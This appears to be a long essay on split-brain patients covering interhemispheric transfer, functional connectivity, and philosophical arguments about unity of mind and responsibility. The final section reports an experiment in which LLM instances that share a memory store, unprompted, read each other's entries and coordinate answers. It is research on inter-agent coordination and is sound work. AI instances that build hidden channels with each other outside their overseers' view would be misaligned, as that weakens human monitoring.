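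Even after full surgery, a light on one side can trigger the opposite hand with an average delay of about 50 ms. L.B. took about 670 ms longer to name a digit in his left visual field than one in his right. So information that something has appeared gets through far more quickly than information about what it is, if the latter gets through at all. But the 50 ms delay may not be the time a signal takes to cross the brain. Pressing a button needs little finger skill, so the hemisphere that sees the light could move the hand on its own side through slower, uncrossed fibres.

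Part of the gain from a second light is statistical. Suppose a person takes either 300 or 400 ms to respond to a single light, with equal probability. The average is 350 ms. With two lights, each hemisphere responds independently, and the person presses the button when the faster one finishes. At least one hemisphere takes 300 ms on three trials out of four, so the average falls to 325 ms even though no information has passed between them. If the two possible times were 300 and 500 ms, the gain would be 50 ms instead of 25, so more variable responses alone would make a patient's gain larger.

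A race can speed up responses only so much, though. If someone responds within 300 ms on 20% of trials with a left light and 20% with a right light, a race can produce responses that fast on at most 40% of trials with both. Reuter-Lorenz, Nozawa and colleagues (1995), in *Fate of neglected targets*, found that J.W. gained more from the second light than a race could explain. Yet his accuracy in reporting the left light dropped by 34% when there was also a light on the right. The left light could apparently speed up his response even when he did not report it.

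Reuter-Lorenz and colleagues suggested that the hemispheres compete over the response. In their account, when a single light reaches one hemisphere, the other holds the response back. Two lights engage both hemispheres, so neither holds it back. The psychologist Jeff Miller proposed that a fast response always needs both hemispheres to be active. In an intact brain, the hemisphere that receives the light activates the other through the corpus callosum. After surgery this takes longer, unless a second light activates the other hemisphere directly. In both accounts, a second light speeds responses more after surgery because responses to a single light have become slower.

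*Fast Visuomotor Processing of Redundant Targets* states that later experiments ruled out the first of these models. It also describes a model by Corballis and colleagues in which the corpus callosum normally suppresses the combining of signals from the two sides, and surgery removes that suppression.

Westerhausen found that patients with a full section were about 71 ms slower than controls with two lights and 143 ms slower with one. Slower responses to single lights would not explain the delay with two, but epilepsy or the operation itself may have slowed patients in general. If that accounts for about 71 ms in both conditions, patients were slowed by roughly another 72 ms with single lights, as one would expect from Miller's account. But the studies compared patients with healthy people rather than with others who had epilepsy, so the size of any general slowing is a guess.

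The superior colliculus is a plausible place for signals from the two lights to combine. *Deafferentation of the Superior Colliculus Abolishes Spatial Summation of Redundant Visual Signals* (van Koningsbruggen, Koller and Rafal, 2017) describes two patients in whom a bleed or an injury had cut off visual signals to the colliculus on one side. The redundant-target effect disappeared in both. These two cases do not show whether the colliculus also produces the unusually large effect after callosotomy.

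### Activity that stays correlated

Researchers also look for surviving links with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. When the signals in two regions rise and fall together, researchers say the regions have functional connectivity. In an intact brain, signals in matching areas of the two hemispheres are strongly correlated even when the person is lying still with no task.

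Roland, Snyder and colleagues (2017), in *On the role of the corpus callosum in interhemispheric functional connectivity*, scanned 22 epilepsy patients before surgery and a day afterwards. In the 16 who had a full callosotomy, the correlation between activity in the two hemispheres fell to almost nothing in the parts of the frontal and parietal lobes that combine information from several senses. In the areas that first handle vision, touch and movement, it fell but did not disappear. Three patients, two of them with a full callosotomy, were scanned again two to seven years later, and none showed signs that the correlation had recovered.

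Roland and colleagues think the thalamus helps maintain the remaining correlation, since it connects most strongly to those same visual, touch and movement areas. Others suspect the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity*, a scanning study of callosotomy patients, describes a proposed loop in which the cortex sends signals to the cerebellum through the brainstem and receives signals back through the thalamus. Activity from the two hemispheres could meet in this loop.

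Iammarino, Marcantoni and colleagues (2025), in *Cerebellar Functional Connectivity Reorganization in a Split-Brain Patient*, compared a 53-year-old split-brain man who had epilepsy with a healthy 31-year-old woman. Correlations between cerebellum and cortex differed in 11 of 18 cerebellar regions, and were mostly higher in the patient. The two people differed in more than the surgery, so this result could have many causes, and the researchers present the work as a pilot study. The cerebellar route remains a suggestion, and nobody has shown what information patients could send through it.

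Scans have not clarified the role of the anterior commissure, a bundle that mainly joins the temporal lobes and areas involved in smell. Roland and colleagues cite a study of three monkeys in which cutting the corpus callosum greatly reduced correlation between the hemispheres only if the anterior commissure was cut too. But in the human cases they cite, a six-year-old boy who kept his anterior commissure lost most of the correlation, while a patient who had lost both bundles still had some of it four decades later. In behavioural tests, Gazzaniga found no difference in visual transfer between patients with and without the commissure. The crossing delay was longer after commissurotomy than after callosotomy, as expected if the commissure carries a useful signal, but the difference was not statistically significant.

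Correlation is also poor evidence that anything crossed. Suppose the activity in each hemisphere is the sum of a common input and some independent noise. The correlation between the hemispheres is then

common variance ÷ (common variance + noise variance).

If the two variances are equal, the correlation is 0.5, even though neither hemisphere has sent the other a signal. Similarly, two neighbours watching the same football match in separate flats will cheer at the same moments.

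In *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by scanning eight patients, six of them with a full callosotomy, at rest and then during 15 minutes of film. Correlation between the hemispheres increased during the film, including beyond the areas for sensation and movement. The film gave both hemispheres much the same pictures and sounds at the same time, but it could not have repaired any nerve fibres.

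At rest, with no film to watch, the hemispheres still share inputs. The brainstem raises and lowers the alertness of both, and the thalamus may also drive activity in both. If their activity remains correlated after the surgery, the correlation could therefore come from these shared inputs or from signals passing between the hemispheres.

A low correlation doesn't rule out an exchange either. These scans pick up fluctuations that take more than ten seconds per cycle, while a person can respond to a light on one side with the opposite hand in a fraction of a second. A brief signal meaning "stop" or "something on the left" might not show up in the scans. A more informative test would be to show a picture to one hemisphere and look for information about it in the other, while recording eye and face movements to catch any cues.

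### A centimetre of corpus callosum

The strongest evidence about the limits of all these routes comes from Bekir and colleagues' comparison of four patients. BT kept a centimetre of splenium and passed every test, while the other three had a full callosotomy and showed the disconnection syndrome. All four kept the anterior commissure, two other small commissures and everything below the cortex, so these routes were not enough to prevent the syndrome.

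The bedside tests were short, and some of the failures are less certain than they look. NR named 3 of 5 objects placed in his left hand. Bekir and colleagues count this as chance, assuming a one-in-five chance of guessing each object, but guessing would give at least 3 correct answers only about 6% of the time. His failures to match touches across his hands (3 of 8) and finger counts across his visual fields (4 of 10) are better evidence. NR was also tested only six months after his surgery. TJ's score of 4 out of 30 across the hands is the firmest result.

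Scans support the contrast. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that patients with a partial callosotomy kept widespread correlation between the hemispheres, even with only a centimetre of splenium left, while those with a full callosotomy lost much of it. The study compared six patients, four of them with a full callosotomy, with 100 healthy adults, according to PsyPost's *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*. It is hard to see why common input, which could raise the correlation in every patient, would raise it much more in those who kept some callosal fibres.

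A centimetre may be enough because signals can take a detour. Roland and colleagues noticed that a partial callosotomy reduced correlation between the frontal lobes less than a full one did, although both operations cut the direct frontal fibres. They suggested that activity travels backwards in one hemisphere, crosses through the spared splenium and travels forwards in the other. Even 1% of the corpus callosum's fibres would be about two million.

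Earlier patients with similar remnants did worse. Funnell and colleagues describe a group who had kept only a third of the splenium. Only visual information crossed in these patients. According to Bekir and colleagues, researchers had tested such patients within about six months of surgery, whereas BT had almost six years to recover. Nobody tested BT soon after his operation, so we don't know whether he ever had the syndrome. Testing new patients repeatedly after partial surgery, starting in the first weeks, would show whether the ability returns and how long it takes.

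Small remnants can also have strange effects. Funnell and colleagues tested a woman, evidently V.P., whose surgeons believed the cut was complete until a scan five years later showed surviving fibres at both ends. She could not say whether two objects in opposite visual fields differed in colour, size, shape or number. But when "break" appeared on one side and "fast" on the other, she drew a breakfast. The patient in Kingstone and Gazzaniga's original experiment, who had no spared fibres, never drew a combined meaning of this kind. With easier pairs such as "tooth" and "brush", he made many more combined drawings when he could see the paper than when it was hidden, further evidence that he combined the words on the page.

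Her rhyming was just as uneven. She was 77% accurate at judging whether words in opposite visual fields rhymed when they both looked and sounded alike, as "look" and "book" do. She was at chance with words that sound alike but look different, such as "rule" and "tool". Funnell and colleagues suggest that the front remnant carried some meaning while the rear one carried a degraded version of how the words looked or sounded. A patient can therefore appear fully split in one test and partly connected in another.

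That is a serious problem for the older literature. L.B. and N.G., who provided most of the evidence for complex transfer, had their surgery long before MRI could confirm that the cut was complete. If either had a few working fibres left, that patient's successes would be weak evidence about the midbrain or the cerebellum. Failures in patients whose scans show a complete cut are safer evidence, because they show that the remaining routes were not enough for that task.

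Even so, spared fibres are only a possible explanation for L.B. and N.G. Both were among four commissurotomy patients whose crossing delay averaged 60.6 ms, compared with 8.8 ms in patients with an intact splenium. If either had a remnant as effective as BT's, that patient's delay should be closer to 8.8 ms, although nobody has published BT's own delay. A remnant like V.P.'s, which carried some meaning but little visual detail, might not have shortened the delay at all.

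Spared fibres also cannot easily explain the newer reports that patients can identify things in either visual field with either hand or in words. In the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), a set of conference abstracts, Edward de Haan says that scans confirmed a complete cut in the patients behind those reports. At the same session, Michael Miller described testing some of the new German patients on a computerized version of the same task, using an eye-tracker, and finding no sign of unified control.

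In patients with a verified full cut, there is good evidence that the remaining routes carry information that something has appeared, roughly where it is, and perhaps a crude property such as its size. This information arrives quickly enough to guide the eyes or trigger a hand, but J.W. could not use it to judge the order of two flashes. Whether these routes can carry an object's identity or meaning is still in dispute. Bekir and colleagues' German patients had had a full callosotomy six months to three years before testing, while DDC and others in the Italian group had lived with theirs for much longer. Slow reorganization of the brain or years of practice with cues could explain the difference in their results. If so, the German patients should begin to name things in their left visual fields as the years pass, and recordings of their eyes, faces and hands made from the start could help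 show which explanation is right.

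## Philosophical arguments about unity achieved through the outside world

After split-brain surgery, some information still crosses between the hemispheres through nerves below the cortex, and some reaches both through glances, gestures and a shared scene. Philosophers disagree about whether the route affects how many minds the patient has. When a turn of the head gives both hemispheres information that the corpus callosum used to carry, it may help unite them into one mind, or it may only help two minds coordinate.

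The answer may differ for experience, action and responsibility. A patient's experience is unified if everything the patient is experiencing at that moment belongs to a single point of view. Action is unified if one set of intentions guides the body. Responsibility is unified if a single party can make a promise and be blamed for breaking it. One kind of unity can exist without another. Eight rowers can move a boat together without feeling each other's blisters, and a married couple can owe a single debt.

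### Why neither one mind nor two seems to fit

The modern debate goes back to Nagel's *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness* (1971). Suppose an experimenter flashes "key" to a patient's right hemisphere and "ring" to the left. The patient says "ring" while the left hand picks out a picture of a key. A single mind that had both words should be able to combine them, so this result counts against the patient having one mind. But the same patient walks, cooks and chats like anyone else, which is hard to explain if there are two. Nagel suggested that such patients may not have any whole number of minds.

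Downey (2017), in *Split-brain syndrome and extended perceptual consciousness*, quotes Nagel's two reasons for rejecting the view that split-brain patients have one mind in ordinary life and two during experiments. First, an experiment does not change the patient's brain, so nothing explains why a second mind should appear and then vanish. Second, even during the experiment, the patient acts largely as one individual, apart from responses to the few stimuli that reach the hemispheres separately. If two minds can cooperate that well in the laboratory, they could also do so in ordinary life.

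Downey points out that the first reason depends on the assumption that only a change inside the brain could divide a mind. The second reason does not, but it weakens one side of Nagel's puzzle, because if two minds could cooperate so smoothly, ordinary, well-coordinated behavior is poor evidence that there is only one.

Split-brain patients' everyday behaviour may also be less ordinary than it looks. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter, in The Brains Blog's *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, describes a 1985 study of six patients' behaviour in daily life. All six had behavioural oddities that were apparently lasting effects of the surgery. The researchers tentatively suggested that conflict between the hemispheres might explain some of them.

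One way to make sense of "no whole number" is partial unity. A person might have a thought in each hemisphere and a feeling that accompanies both, although the two thoughts never occur together in one experience. In *Issues of Unity and Objectivity*, Lockwood (1994) says he came to this idea by imagining his own corpus callosum being cut one fibre at a time. He reasoned that if he began with one consciousness and ended with two, the change had to be gradual.

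Lockwood discusses an experiment in which a mildly pornographic picture reached only a patient's right hemisphere. The patient became embarrassed but could not say why. A single feeling of embarrassment, arising below the cortex, may have accompanied separate thoughts in the two hemispheres, or each hemisphere may have felt its own embarrassment. Lockwood preferred the first description but came to think the evidence fitted both.

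Hurley (1994), in *Unity and Objectivity*, argues that introspection could never settle whether a patient has one shared feeling or two matching ones, because the patient would notice the same things and give the same reports either way. If there is a fact about which description is right, it must depend on something other than how things feel.

Looking around a room raises the same difficulty. When a patient glances to both sides of a kitchen, each hemisphere receives information about the kettle and the mug. The result could be one experience of the kitchen or two very similar ones. Two people at the same table also see the same kettle and mug, but nobody thinks this joins their minds.

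### Hurley's imaginary patient

Some people are born without a corpus callosum. They pass almost all the tests that split-brain patients fail, even when they have to keep their eyes still, so they probably rely on other pathways inside the brain. Hurley imagines someone otherwise like them who has instead relied since infancy on head and eye movements, and on cues from one hemisphere to the other, to get information to both sides of the brain. Hurley sees no reason in principle why these outside routes could not support a single consciousness.

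If so, an experimenter who made this person stare at a dot might divide the person's consciousness for as long as the restriction lasted, rather than just block a source of information. Hurley does not think the same applies to a patient who has just had surgery. For that patient, the same head movements would look more like messages between two separate centres of consciousness.

The argument depends on functionalism, the view that something is part of a mind because of the job it does, not because of what it is made of or where it is. If the corpus callosum helps unify experience because of the job it does, anything else that does the same job should help too. Lockwood rejects functionalism. He thinks the physical basis of unity should be wherever the physical basis of consciousness is, and that there is good reason to place both inside the head.

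Hurley concludes only that a link is not disqualified merely because it runs outside the nervous system. She does not say which outside links are good enough, and in 1994 she admitted that the criteria "remain to be specified". According to Downey, her book *Consciousness in Action* (1998) offered a test. If a patient deliberately tilts their head to inform the other hemisphere, that suggests two centres of consciousness working together. If the tilt is automatic and the patient doesn't notice it, it can count as part of the machinery of a single centre.

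A common objection is that Hurley confuses what causes an experience with what the experience consists of. Switching on a lamp lets someone see the kitchen, but the switch is not part of their seeing. *Showtime at the Cartesian Theater*, a defence of Hurley, replies that this objection overlooks her reliance on dynamical explanation, which accounts for behaviour by how a whole system changes over time. When someone reaches for a cup, each movement changes what they see, and what they see changes the next movement, so causes are harder to separate from parts than in the lamp example.

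That reply works better for a continuous loop than for a single glance, but even a continuous loop may not be enough for unity. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs continuously respond to each other's movements, yet they remain two people.

### Two people can do this too

The sofa example leads to the main argument against Hurley. It has three premises:

1. Two people can inform each other through looks, gestures and words, and however well they do it, they still have two minds.
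2. One hemisphere cues the other in the same way, by producing a movement that the other senses.
3. If this kind of link leaves two people with two minds, it cannot turn two hemispheres into one mind.

Cuing therefore does not unify a mind. Some people would add that cuing shows there were two minds to begin with, because a cue needs a sender and a receiver.

Lockwood argues that if outside communication from birth could unify the mind of Hurley's imaginary patient, then conjoined twins attached very close to the head should be able to share a consciousness in the same way, at least in part. He finds this absurd, but concedes that someone else might accept the conclusion rather than give up the theory.

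The added claim about senders and receivers is the easiest part to reject. A cue needs a sender and a receiver, but neither has to be a mind. The visual areas of an intact brain send signals to the areas that produce speech, and nobody counts these areas as two minds. A single mind can also be both sender and receiver at different times, as when someone writes a shopping list in the morning and reads it in the afternoon.

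A defender of Hurley can also attack the second premise by arguing that cuing inside one body is constant, fast and unnoticed, while messages between people are not. Cuing is constant in the sense that the hemispheres are always together, but conjoined twins are also always together, and they are still two people.

A weaker reply is that cues are slower than the corpus callosum. Downey sees no principled reason why they should be, but even a well-practised cue has to go out through a muscle and come back through the senses.

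Patients seem to notice their cues only some of the time. Downey cites an observation that N.G. began to pause during a test and point her chin at an item before pointing to it with her hand. When the experimenter asked her to keep her head still, she again pointed right away. That looks like a strategy she could control. Other cues may be too small for patients to notice. But two musicians playing a duet also make tiny adjustments to each other's timing without noticing, so unnoticed cues don't distinguish one mind from two either.

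These replies weaken the second premise but do not refute it. They show that the comparison with two people chatting is unfair. A better comparison is with two people who can never part and have practised together for years, though even they would probably not share experiences such as a headache.

Brain tissue connects Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins who are joined at the head. According to Schechter, their parents apparently learned that Tatiana disliked ketchup when she tried to scrape it off her tongue while only Krista was eating it. Schechter thinks it is better to say that each girl has her own experience of the taste than that they share one, because the taste becomes part of two different psychologies. If she is right, two minds can remain separate even when a direct nerve link passes a sensation from one brain to the other.

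This supports Hurley's modest conclusion, since it suggests that whether there is one mind or two does not depend simply on whether the two sides are connected by nerves or by something else. How much information the link carries, and how each side uses it, probably matter more. But frowns, pointing fingers and other known cues do badly in both respects.

The two-people objection is also mainly about experience. It has much less force against the idea that cues can unify action, because people with separate experiences can still act together. It has almost no force against the idea of unified responsibility, since groups of people often take on joint obligations.

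### Notebooks and practised cues

In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a general argument that minds can extend into the world. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a notebook of anything he needs to remember. He always carries it, finds things in it easily and trusts its contents. When he looks up the address of a museum, the notebook does what memory does for other people. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook is part of his mind, on the principle that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it should also count outside.

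This seems to help Hurley, since patients always have their bodies with them. But a hemisphere, unlike a notebook, may have a point of view, and Otto's case shows at most that a mind can include a useful object. If each hemisphere relies on the other as Otto relies on his notebook, the result could equally be one extended mind or two minds that each use the other as a resource.

It also concerns memory and belief more than experience. Downey notes that Clark himself has argued against extending consciousness beyond the brain, on the grounds that only the brain processes information with the precision and timing that consciousness needs. So someone can accept that Otto's notebook is part of his memory and still deny that a frown could unify a patient's experience.

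Downey nevertheless applies the argument to split-brain perception. He avoids part of the difficulty by defining information as conscious if it guides action, affects thought and is available for a spoken report. Soon after the operation, each hemisphere's information guides behaviour separately, so by this definition there are two centres of consciousness. With practice, the patient learns to pass information through the body and surroundings automatically. The contents of both hemispheres then guide behaviour together, and Downey concludes that there is one centre again. He calls this skill "constitutive cross-cueing" because he takes the practised cues to be part of perception and not just an aid to it.

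Downey uses the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's five-stage account of learning to show how patients could acquire the skill. In this account, a learner progresses from a novice who follows explicit rules to an expert who responds without thinking. Downey places N.G. at the first stage because her chin-pointing was deliberate, and R.M., tested four months after surgery, at the second. When R.M. held a watch in his left hand, he lifted it to his left ear and still called it a pencil. He could name an ashtray only after his left hand struck it against the table, making a distinctive sound. Downey's expert is C.C., tested eight years after surgery, who could identify familiar objects from very slight sensory cues. Downey thinks his verbal IQ of 65 makes a deliberate strategy unlikely.

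Comparing R.M. with C.C. is a weak test of learning because they are different people. Downey accepts that his examples are speculative, and they do not fit his conclusion well. When L.B., whom he places just below expert level, saw a picture of a tree on his left, his hands formed a triangle and he said "teepee". The cue conveyed the object's rough shape but not its identity. Even C.C.'s cues sometimes led him only to a related answer. Downey's own definition seems to require that everything in one hemisphere be available to the other. Automatic cuing is not enough to achieve this, because a cue can become automatic without carrying any more information.

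Downey has a better answer to Nagel's first objection. If unity depends partly on cues and eye movements, then an experiment that blocks them removes part of what unified the patient's consciousness. That would explain how a patient could have one consciousness at home and two in the laboratory without any further cut to the brain. Nagel's other objection remains, because even while a picture flashes to one side, both hemispheres hear the experimenter and feel the chair, and the patient follows the instructions. Blocking a few cues would at most separate some experiences from others, so Downey's theory fits partial unity better than a complete split.

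He suggests testing his theory by recording patients' eye and head movements in the first weeks after surgery and again over the following years. If patients learn to pass information through movement, their movement patterns should change markedly. Such a change would be good evidence of learned coordination, but two separate minds in one body would have just as much reason to learn to coordinate. Researchers could therefore learn from the recordings how action becomes more unified, but not whether experience does.

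Downey leaves the case of conjoined twins open. He says a defender of his view could either require the connected parts of the brain to be physically close, which might exclude the twins, or accept that twins and even larger groups might come to share a consciousness. Requiring physical closeness gives location back some of the importance that Hurley had tried to remove.

### One stream that moves

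Bayne (2008), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, defends a "switch model", taken from the psychologist Jerre Levy, in which consciousness moves rapidly between the hemispheres as attention shifts. While one hemisphere contributes to consciousness, information in the other is mostly unconscious. On this model, there are never two streams of consciousness to join. Bayne accepts that the patient in the key and ring experiment can be conscious of each word. He also finds it plausible that someone who experienced both words together would have an experience of the pair, which the patient seems to lack. But he denies that the patient experiences the two words at the same time.

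Much of the evidence comes from Levy's work, including the 1972 experiment with split faces. On the vast majority of trials the patient gave a single answer, and nothing in their words or expression suggested that the other hemisphere disagreed. If two conscious observers had seen different faces, one might sometimes have objected to the other's answer. The model also fits the finding that J.W. could not prepare for a digit in two places at once.

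Bayne's account fits other results less well. Patients can search two halves of a display at the same time, and can copy different shapes with their two hands better than other people can. Bayne could reply that one side of the work is unconscious. But he argues in the same paper that the right hemisphere must sometimes be conscious because it can do things too complex for any known unconscious system. If complexity is a sign of consciousness when the right hemisphere works alone, it should also be a sign when both hemispheres do complex things at once.

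Patients also rarely report sudden changes in what they experience. Bayne suggests that switches may be uncommon outside the laboratory, with the left hemisphere in charge most of the time. He adds that brain damage can leave patients unaware of its effects. In a well-known study, patients who ignored things on their left imagined standing in Milan's cathedral square and described only the buildings on the right. When they imagined standing at the opposite end, they named the buildings they had just left out and omitted the others. They showed no concern about the mismatch.

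Bayne's paper does not discuss cross-cuing, but the switch model suggests an account of it. In the red-or-green test, the patient would first be conscious of red through the right hemisphere. Consciousness would then move to the left hemisphere, which would guess "green". Next, consciousness would return to the right, which would hear the mistake and frown, and then move back to the left, which would feel the frown and say "red". The frown would work like a note that someone leaves for themselves, carrying information between two moments of one mind and not between two minds.

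This is a different answer to the two-people objection from Hurley's. The patient's experience was never divided at any one moment, so the cue does not have to unify anything. But the account requires either that consciousness switches between the hemispheres very often, or that the right hemisphere can hear a wrong answer and frown without being conscious at the time. Frequent switches would make it more surprising that patients don't notice them. Frowning at a spoken word is a fairly complex response, and Bayne thinks complex responses are usually a sign of consciousness.

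Bayne also questions whether a shared scene is enough to unify action. Two hemispheres could receive the same information and respond differently, because each might find different things important. If both see a running tap, for example, one may turn it off while the other leaves it alone. To act as one, they need a way to both share what they know and settle on a response.

### Two minds that take themselves for one

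Schechter takes almost the opposite view to Bayne, arguing that a split-brain patient has two thinkers, each with its own experiences and intentions. She relies on the distinction between direct and indirect interaction much as Lockwood relies on the boundary of the brain. When someone wants coffee and remembers where the café is, the desire and the memory affect each other directly. If one person has the desire and another has the memory, one of them has to say or do something that the other perceives. Cross-cuing is indirect in this way, so Schechter can treat it as a sign of two minds.

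Hurley would treat a deliberate cue in the same way. The two views differ on cues that nobody intends or notices. An automatic eye movement may not be an action in the ordinary sense, and its signal may never become a perception the patient could describe. If so, it is unclear whether the interaction still counts as indirect, and Schechter's distinction does not settle whether automatic cues could belong to a single mind.

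She considers surviving nerve pathways a more serious difficulty, because they let the hemispheres interact without any outward behaviour. She replies that the interaction she finds in the control of movement seems to occur at a low level, after each hemisphere has formed its intentions. She argues that for there to be two agents, each must be able to decide independently, even though a shared body makes it hard for either to act on a decision without the other's cooperation.

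The evidence for separate decisions is uneven. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016), in *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism*, describe experiments from 1977 with a patient called P.S., whose right hemisphere could answer questions by arranging Scrabble tiles. Asked what job he wanted, he spelled out "automobile race". In conversation, with his left hemisphere controlling speech, he regularly said he wanted to be a draftsman. The two hemispheres may have had different ambitions, but many people with intact brains would also answer that question differently on different days.

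P.S.'s ratings of words are no more conclusive. In one experiment he rated words by pointing to a number from 1 for good to 7 for bad, and the two hemispheres' answers differed by at least 4 points for 6 of the 12 words. In another he chose from five options ranging from "like very much" to "dislike very much", and the hemispheres agreed on 12 of 16 words. His right hemisphere rated his own name as bad in the first experiment but liked it very much in the second. It may have misunderstood the first scale, in which case the first experiment is weak evidence that the hemispheres held separate opinions.

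Two agents can have compatible plans, so Schechter's case does not depend on open conflict. Conjoined twins, for example, are separate people who coordinate all day. A patient's smooth behaviour could therefore come from one agent or from two that cooperate well. Bayne and Schechter both co-wrote the review by de Haan and colleagues, which left the question open.

Whether the hemispheres are connected by nerves or through the outside world matters less for unity of action than for unity of experience. A rowing crew is one agent in the limited sense that its members share a goal, respond to each other in time and stop each other's mistakes. Two hemispheres could meet that standard using cues, at least in tasks that need little information or speed. A stronger kind of unity would require a single decision process that weighs the reasons available to both. The left hemisphere can learn from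 a frown that an answer is wrong, but not why, so such cues are much better for coordinating decisions than for merging them.

Schechter's position is unusual because she holds that a split-brain patient has two minds but is one person. Neither hemisphere seems to recognize that another thinker shares its body. When two people cue each other, each knows that the other exists, but a split-brain patient who frowns at a wrong answer has apparently never thought of the frown as a message to somebody else. In this respect the two-people objection relies on a poor comparison, even if Schechter is right that there are two minds.

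In an example from Marinsek and Gazzaniga, L.B.'s hand gave three thumbs-down signs in a row while his right hemisphere was judging pictures. When the experimenter questioned the third, L.B. remarked, "Guess I'm antisocial." His left hemisphere had not received the pictures, but it treated the judgements as his own. Patients still treat their actions as their own when their hands are in conflict. One of the earliest patients, who found herself putting on a dress with one hand and pulling it off with the other, complained that the muscles on her left side were badly coordinated, and did not suggest that someone else was moving them.

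### Who answers for what the left hand does

Suppose a patient's left hand slips a bar of chocolate into a coat pocket in a shop. If the right hemisphere began the movement, the hemisphere that later talks to the shop assistant may not have intended it. The shop assistant has to decide how to respond, even though philosophers may disagree for years about whether the patient has one stream of experience or two.

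A reasonable answer would start with what the patient could have known and done. The left hemisphere can see the hand, feel the coat move and hear the assistant's question, and it can use the right hand to put the chocolate back. If it had time to do so but let the theft continue, it shares the blame, whether the information arrived through a nerve or through the eyes. If the hand acted too quickly for any information to reach the left hemisphere, there is much less reason to blame it, though perhaps it should still apologize and pay.

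So an outside link can contribute more to responsibility than to experience. Responsibility requires information that arrives in time for someone to act on it and someone who can accept correction afterwards, but it doesn't require a single point of view. A company can be liable for a broken contract even if no single employee knew everything that went wrong.

The patient's own acceptance of responsibility helps, but it can mislead because the left hemisphere tends to invent reasons. Marinsek and Gazzaniga describe a patient who stood up after a command to stand reached only his right hemisphere, and then explained that he was thirsty and wanted a drink. A patient who says "I took the chocolate because I was hungry" might be as sincere and as mistaken as he was. The statement shows that the patient is willing to answer for the act, but not that the speaking hemisphere knew about it at the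 time.

If, as Schechter holds, a patient is one person with two subjects of experience, it may make sense to hold that person to a promise or ask them to pay for the chocolate. But a harsher punishment would be harder to justify, because a subject who had no part in the decision would suffer it too.

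## Experiments with model instances that share only a store

Experimenters can control the channels between model instances much more fully than those between hemispheres. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, used this control to ask whether instances that share a store will coordinate when they have been told nothing about each other.

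In each run, four instances of one model worked at the same time. Each had a short arithmetic task and access to a key-value store, which keeps values under short names called keys. Two of the tasks were self-contained, and the other two were halves of one calculation that neither instance had enough information to finish alone. The researchers described the store to each instance as a place in its own workspace for saving intermediate results, and never mentioned other instances, messages or sharing.

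At each step, an instance could list the keys, read the value under one key, write a value or submit its answer. It had at most 20 steps. Entries carried no author's name, so an instance could not tell its own from anyone else's. The instructions also included a routine request to keep working through obstacles and "check your workspace again before submitting".

### One run, step by step

The run that Abrahamsson and colleagues publish in full used GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. One instance had to add the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and another the digits of 659838, which gives 39. In their tasks, these sums were labeled C_B and C_A, and the final answer was their product. Neither instance had the other's number. The remaining two instances each had to find the eighth term of a sequence, 52 for one and 77 for the other.

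All four began by listing the keys and found the store empty. One of the paired instances then saved 34 under C_B, and the other saved 39 under C_A. Both listed the keys again, and each read the value it lacked. They listed the keys once more and submitted 1326, which is 34 × 39. The run took less than three minutes.

The two instances with sequences both saved their results under the name "eighth_term". The second to write replaced the first one's 52 with its own 77. When the first looked up its result, it got 77, noted that this was wrong and submitted 52.

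The two instances had chosen the same name after seeing only an empty store, so neither could have got it from the other. Copies of one model with similar tasks tend to make similar choices. But the instances could not have both arrived at 34 or 39 this way, because each value came from a random number that only one instance had, so the values had to pass through the store.

### Closing and refilling the store

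Two researchers at the same university each built a version of the experiment, the second working from a written protocol without access to the original system. For the tests in the table below, both versions followed a design that the researchers had fixed before collecting any data. Each row covers 50 runs of GPT-6 Astra per version, with the original version's result first.

| Set-up | Runs in which an instance read another's entry | Runs in which both paired instances gave the right answer |
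| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared store, with the request to check again | 50 and 50 | 49 and 47 |
| Private stores, with the request to check again | impossible | 0 and 0 |
| Shared store, without the request | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Shared store with both halves already in it | not comparable | 50 and 50 |

With private stores, the instances had the same instructions and the same four operations, but each could reach only its own entries. They still saved their halves in all 50 runs, and they used their stores more than before, repeatedly listing and reading them although the missing value never arrived. Since only the sharing had changed, the shared store must have made the joint successes possible.

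The instances were unlikely to succeed by guessing. In some runs, the missing half was a remainder after division by 97, with 96 possible values. In the others, it was a digit sum, and even the best guess at the digit sum of a random six-digit number is right only about 6% of the time. Both instances had to be right for a run to count as a success. Across the two versions in the main study, there were 1,214 valid runs in which no instance read another's entry, and none ended in joint success.

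The request to check again mattered because every paired instance listed the keys at its first step, before anyone had written anything. The partner's entry usually appeared one step later, so an instance had to look again to find it. With the request, 99 of 100 paired instances in the original version and 97 of 100 in the other looked again after their partner had written, and all of those read the entry. Without the request, none looked again, and they saved their own halves less often, in 28 and 23 of the 50 runs instead of all 50.

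In the original version, GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, also depended on the request. The number of runs in which it read another instance's entry fell from 33 of 50 to 11. The second version showed no such effect, but many of the model's runs in that version were lost to badly formatted replies.

### Models that wrote nothing down

Abrahamsson and colleagues tested nine models in the main study, all with the request to check again. These are the original version's results.

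| Model | Valid runs | A paired instance wrote | An instance read another's entry | Joint success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| GPT-5 nano | 49 | 49 | 45 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 49 | 34 | 26 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96 | 30 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
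| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the models at the bottom of the table, the paired instances rarely or never wrote to the store, so they mostly had no partner's results to find. They did not ignore results that were available. Across both versions, there were 501 valid runs in which an instance saw another instance's entry in a list of keys, and in 493 of those runs an instance read such an entry.

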